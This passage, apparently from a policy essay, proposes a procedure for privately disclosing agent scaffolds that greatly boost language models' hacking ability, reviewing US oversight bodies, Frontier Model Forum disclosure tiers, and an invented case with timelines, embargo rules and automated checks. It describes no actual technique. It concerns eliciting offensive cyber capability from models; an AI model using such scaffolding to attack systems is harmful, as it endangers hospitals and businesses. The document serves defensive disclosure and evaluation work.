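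Finally, CDDC sets no date after which a finder can go public if nobody responds, though the team wanted labs to report their findings within a fixed time.

### What happened to the American institutions

The proposal built on President Biden's 2023 executive order. Reuters' *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (2025) explains that the order required developers of risky AI systems to give the government their safety test results before release. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, this halted the requirement. It also removed the basis for the Commerce Department's proposed rule on regular reporting, which Baker McKenzie's *AI tug-of-war* describes. The CDDC team had already doubted that the order's legal basis was strong enough and had asked Congress for a law. In July 2026, the Congressional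 Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still described compulsory testing before release as something Congress might consider.

The team hoped the US AI Safety Institute would help check findings. The government has since renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and it still tests models. According to CIO Dive, its parent agency announced new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, then took the announcement down.

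The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), issued in June, told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with help from other agencies. The government launched it in July under the name Gold Eagle. It looks a little like CDDC's coordinator, but its job is to find and confirm software vulnerabilities and coordinate patches. It could be useful for flaws that a scaffold finds, but the order has no provision for receiving the scaffold itself.

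Gold Eagle also has problems doing its current job. It can't order companies to fix anything, and at its launch the administration had not explained how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a law firm's guide, confirms that the Treasury manages it. Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology told CIO Dive that neither AI nor cybersecurity was a core competence of the Treasury, and blamed cuts at the cybersecurity agencies. The Treasury had not specifically asked for money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said that the government's promises were overblown but that Gold Eagle could help organisations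 decide what to patch first.

The June order also told agencies to set the level of hacking ability above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The tests behind this threshold are classified, so it does not give finders a public standard. The administration finished the details of its voluntary testing scheme in August without saying which measures it would use, as Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. It still had not published the scheme in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

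In October the president announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure and civil society groups. CDDC would have put CISA in charge of hacking capabilities, but Geller (2026) noted in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA had no visible part in the force. According to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the force has told labs to report incidents. This instruction doesn't cover a scaffold nobody has misused yet, so a procedure for reporting one can't currently depend on the US government to run it.

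### Who should see the method?

CDDC describes how a report should travel but says little about how much of it each person should see. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, has a plan for this in biology. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides the contents of a safety test into three tiers:

| Tier | Who sees it | What it includes |
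|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | The research question, general methods, main results and limitations |
| Trusted networks | Relevant agencies, trusted researchers, other developers and key suppliers | Detailed methods, full descriptions of possible attacks, and "model enhancements" such as scaffolding |
| Private | Those responsible for making the model safe | Specific weaknesses of a model, training data and private test sets |

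Many of the experts whom the Forum consulted wanted evaluators to publish scaffolding, but there was no consensus, so the Forum put scaffolding in the middle tier. As a compromise, it suggests publishing how many hours the work took, or general principles such as the use of tools. If a result shows that a model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may choose to publish little more than the overall level of risk.

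This works well for disclosing a result but less well for disclosing the method. An evaluator can announce that a model does much better with a new scaffold, and governments can respond without seeing the prompts. To share the method, however, an outsider may not belong to any trusted network, and the Forum doesn't explain how to join one. Stating the general principle behind a simple technique can also give away the whole technique. For example, Google added one sentence to a Project Naptime prompt, and others could have written that sentence from a description of it.

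The tiers also don't specify when the method becomes public. The Forum suggests that knowledge of a model's specific weakness could be shared more widely after a patch or a fixed period, such as 12 months. It gives no such period for scaffolds, which are less likely to have a patch.

### An invented case

Suppose Lena, a programmer with no connection to any lab, builds a scaffold for hacking. She tests it on 100 practice tasks, running a cheap open-weight model on her own computers. The model solves 60 of the tasks with her scaffold, compared with 10 with a good public one.

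Before telling anyone, Lena checks whether the comparison is fair. An attempt costs $2 with the public scaffold and $6 with hers, so an attacker could make three attempts with the public one for the price of one with hers. If the attempts were independent, at least one would succeed about 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). The real figure is probably lower, because agents tend to fail at the same tasks again. The gain at equal cost is therefore at least about 33 points, which is too large to be chance with 100 tasks. If another public scaffold had already solved 50 tasks at the same cost as hers, her lead of ten could easily have been luck, and she could have published.

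She then goes through a version of CISA's five questions:

| CISA's heading | Question about the scaffold | Lena's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation status | Are attackers already using it? | She has seen no sign of this |
| Technical impact | How much does it add to the best public scaffold at equal cost? | About 33 points |
| Automatable | Could a beginner start it and leave it running? | Yes |
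| Mission prevalence | How many models and kinds of target does it work on? | Three open-weight models, and common business software |
| Public well-being impact | What could a successful attack do? | Shut down a hospital's computers, if real systems are like her tests |

An official version would need its own headings. CERT/CC's *Modeling Other Decisions and Customization Guidance* encourages organisations to adapt the system but advises them not to change the existing questions, definitions or answers. The four decisions would need new meanings too, since CISA's all come with advice about when to fix the flaw:

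- **Track:** the finder can publish everything.
- **Track\*:** the finder can publish, but also tells an evaluator, who tries the scaffold on new models.
- **Attend:** the finder reports the method privately and publishes only a warning.
- **Act:** the evaluator also alerts senior officials and likely victims immediately, because attackers have the scaffold or many lives are at risk.

Lena's scaffold falls under Attend. It is cheap and easy to use, but nobody seems to be using it in attacks, and the tests used only practice tasks. She would move it to Act if she learned of a real attack.

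| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Lena sends an evaluator her scores, costs and the names of the models, but not the method. |
| 3 | The evaluator has replied, and they agree in writing what she may publish and when. She sends the scaffold by a secure route. |
| 4 | She publishes a short warning, with a hash of the scaffold to prove later that she had it. |
| 14 | The evaluator finishes running the scaffold on tasks that Lena has never seen, and confirms or changes the decision. |
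| 15 | The evaluator tells the models' makers, one closed lab whose model also improved, a government testing body and two security companies. Each says what it will do and by when. |
| 45 | Lena publishes the confirmed result and what each recipient did. The security companies publish advice on detecting the attacks. |
| 90 | Lena and the evaluator decide whether to release the method, and review the decision every 90 days. |

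Lena tells the evaluator first because it has less at stake than a lab. She can tell the makers of the open-weight models later, since they can't recall the copies already released. If the scaffold finds flaws in real software during the tests, she reports each one to the software's maker under the usual rules.

Only a few people see the method at first. If each recipient had a 1% chance of leaking it, the risk of a leak with five recipients would be about 5%, far lower than with the hundred or so recipients in the PHP embargo.

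Lena's warning on day 4 gives the rise from 10% to 60%, the hours she spent, and a note that nobody has yet confirmed the result. The Forum's guidelines would probably let her name the model, since it is already public, and describe the general principle. She leaves both out because Chainguard found the PHP flaw after hearing little more than the product's name, and an agent could search for a scaffold in a similar way. Companies that might be attacked don't need either detail to start patching sooner.

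On day 45, the researcher would disclose the result and how the recipients acted, but not the method. Publishing the scaffold would mainly endanger hospitals and businesses that couldn't make a slow lab act faster. Naming the lab that ignored her would put some pressure on it without helping attackers, though a lab that cares little about its reputation could ignore that pressure.

She releases the method once public scaffolds score within about ten points of hers, or once attackers have it. Otherwise she releases it after 12 months, unless the evaluator can name a specific danger that remains. The Forum gives 12 months as an example for a weakness in a model.

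#### If a recipient stalls

If the first evaluator hasn't answered by day 3, Lena writes to another. She has lost little, because she hasn't yet sent the method. If an evaluator accepts the scaffold but hasn't begun testing by day 14, the agreement lets her take it to another evaluator.

A recipient can ask for more time if it names the work in progress and a finishing date. For example, a lab might need two more weeks to test a model it is about to release. "We are still assessing the report" would not be enough. Lena needs this condition in the agreement before she sends anything, because some labs' disclosure rules would otherwise let them decide when she may speak.

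#### If the method leaks

To avoid a disagreement like the one over whether the PHP embargo had ended, Lena and the evaluator agree in advance on what will end theirs. It ends if working code or the essential prompts appear in public, or if the evaluator confirms that attackers are using the technique. A rumour or another researcher's announcement of a similar score does not end it. One named person at the evaluator decides whether the embargo is over, with a deputy for nights and holidays.

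After a leak, the security companies release their detection advice the same day, and the evaluator alerts government agencies and likely targets. Lena doesn't have to post a clean copy of her scaffold. If only fragments have leaked, a complete version with instructions would still help inexperienced attackers. If complete working code is already circulating, she can give her version to any defender who asks.

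### Objections to the procedure

The procedure needs a threshold, and nobody has agreed on one. The government's standard for hacking ability is secret, and CDDC's categories depend on what people mean by "high". One answer is a relative threshold, such as 20 points above the best public scaffold at equal cost on a shared set of tasks. People can agree on such a measurement without agreeing on how many deaths would make a capability unacceptable.

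But a relative threshold would miss slow progress. Five finders could each publish an eight-point improvement, for a total of 40 points, without any of them having to report. Several experts the CDDC team interviewed worried about small gains adding up this way. Comparing each new scaffold with the best public one from a year earlier would catch most of this. Somebody would still have to maintain the tasks and replace them when agents could solve nearly all of them.

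Reports could also overwhelm the people who receive them. The CDDC team estimated that a coordinator with 15 staff and $8 million a year could handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. It expected most reports to come from five to ten labs. Outsiders could send far more, and Google's suspended bounty for open-source software shows how quickly AI can fill an inbox with poor reports. The team suggested giving known experts an electronic signature so that their reports are read first, but that would not help someone like Lena much.

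For hacking scaffolds, a machine could do the first check. The finder would submit the scaffold in a form that runs by itself, and the evaluator would run it on 20 hidden tasks on an isolated computer. At Lena's costs, each check would cost $120. A person would look at the report only if the agent solved at least eight tasks. A scaffold with a true success rate of 60% would pass about 98% of the time, and one with a rate of 10% would pass less than once in a thousand. Checking 1,000 reports would cost only $120,000 in model use. This wouldn't work for biology, which lacks such a quick check.

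Collecting dangerous scaffolds in one place would also create a target for thieves. The Congressional Research Service raised a similar concern about the June order, because gathering details of models and threats in federal systems could attract attackers. CDDC avoids part of the problem by keeping methods out of the coordinator's files. A scaffold disclosure procedure could do the same if the coordinator kept only the scores, the hash and the contact details, while the evaluator kept the scaffold on a computer with no internet connection and deleted it after the tests. A thief who broke into the coordinator's files would learn which techniques exist but not how to build them. This would reduce the risk but not remove it, because the evaluator would still be worth attacking.

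It is harder to design a procedure that works for finders outside the United States. The CDDC team designed its scheme for the United States and left other countries to later research, naming China and the UK as priorities. Several of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so a Chinese programmer could well make the next discovery, and might be unwilling or unable to report it to an American agency. The team's fallback was a coordinator outside government, similar to CERT/CC, which could suit more finders. Finders could also choose among evaluators in several countries, who would exchange scores but keep the methods within their own borders. Rival governments might accept this because a score is much less sensitive than a scaffold, but there is no sign yet that they would.

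The procedure could also catch ordinary improvements to agents. A better way to keep notes or recover from errors may help with accounting, programming and hacking. If every developer had to test for hacking ability before publishing, many would waste time testing harmless work, and defenders would get useful tools later. But exempting general-purpose scaffolds would let through programs like Cairn, whose author said it wasn't designed for hacking.

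It is probably best to ask for a private report only from people who built their scaffold for a dangerous task or have already measured a large gain on one. Evaluators could test popular general scaffolds after release, although they would sometimes discover a danger too late to contain it. That is a real drawback, but a compulsory check on every scaffold would be very hard to enforce, since anyone can write one at home and post it anonymously. Even for frontier models, which only a few companies can build, the June order says that its testing provisions do not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release.
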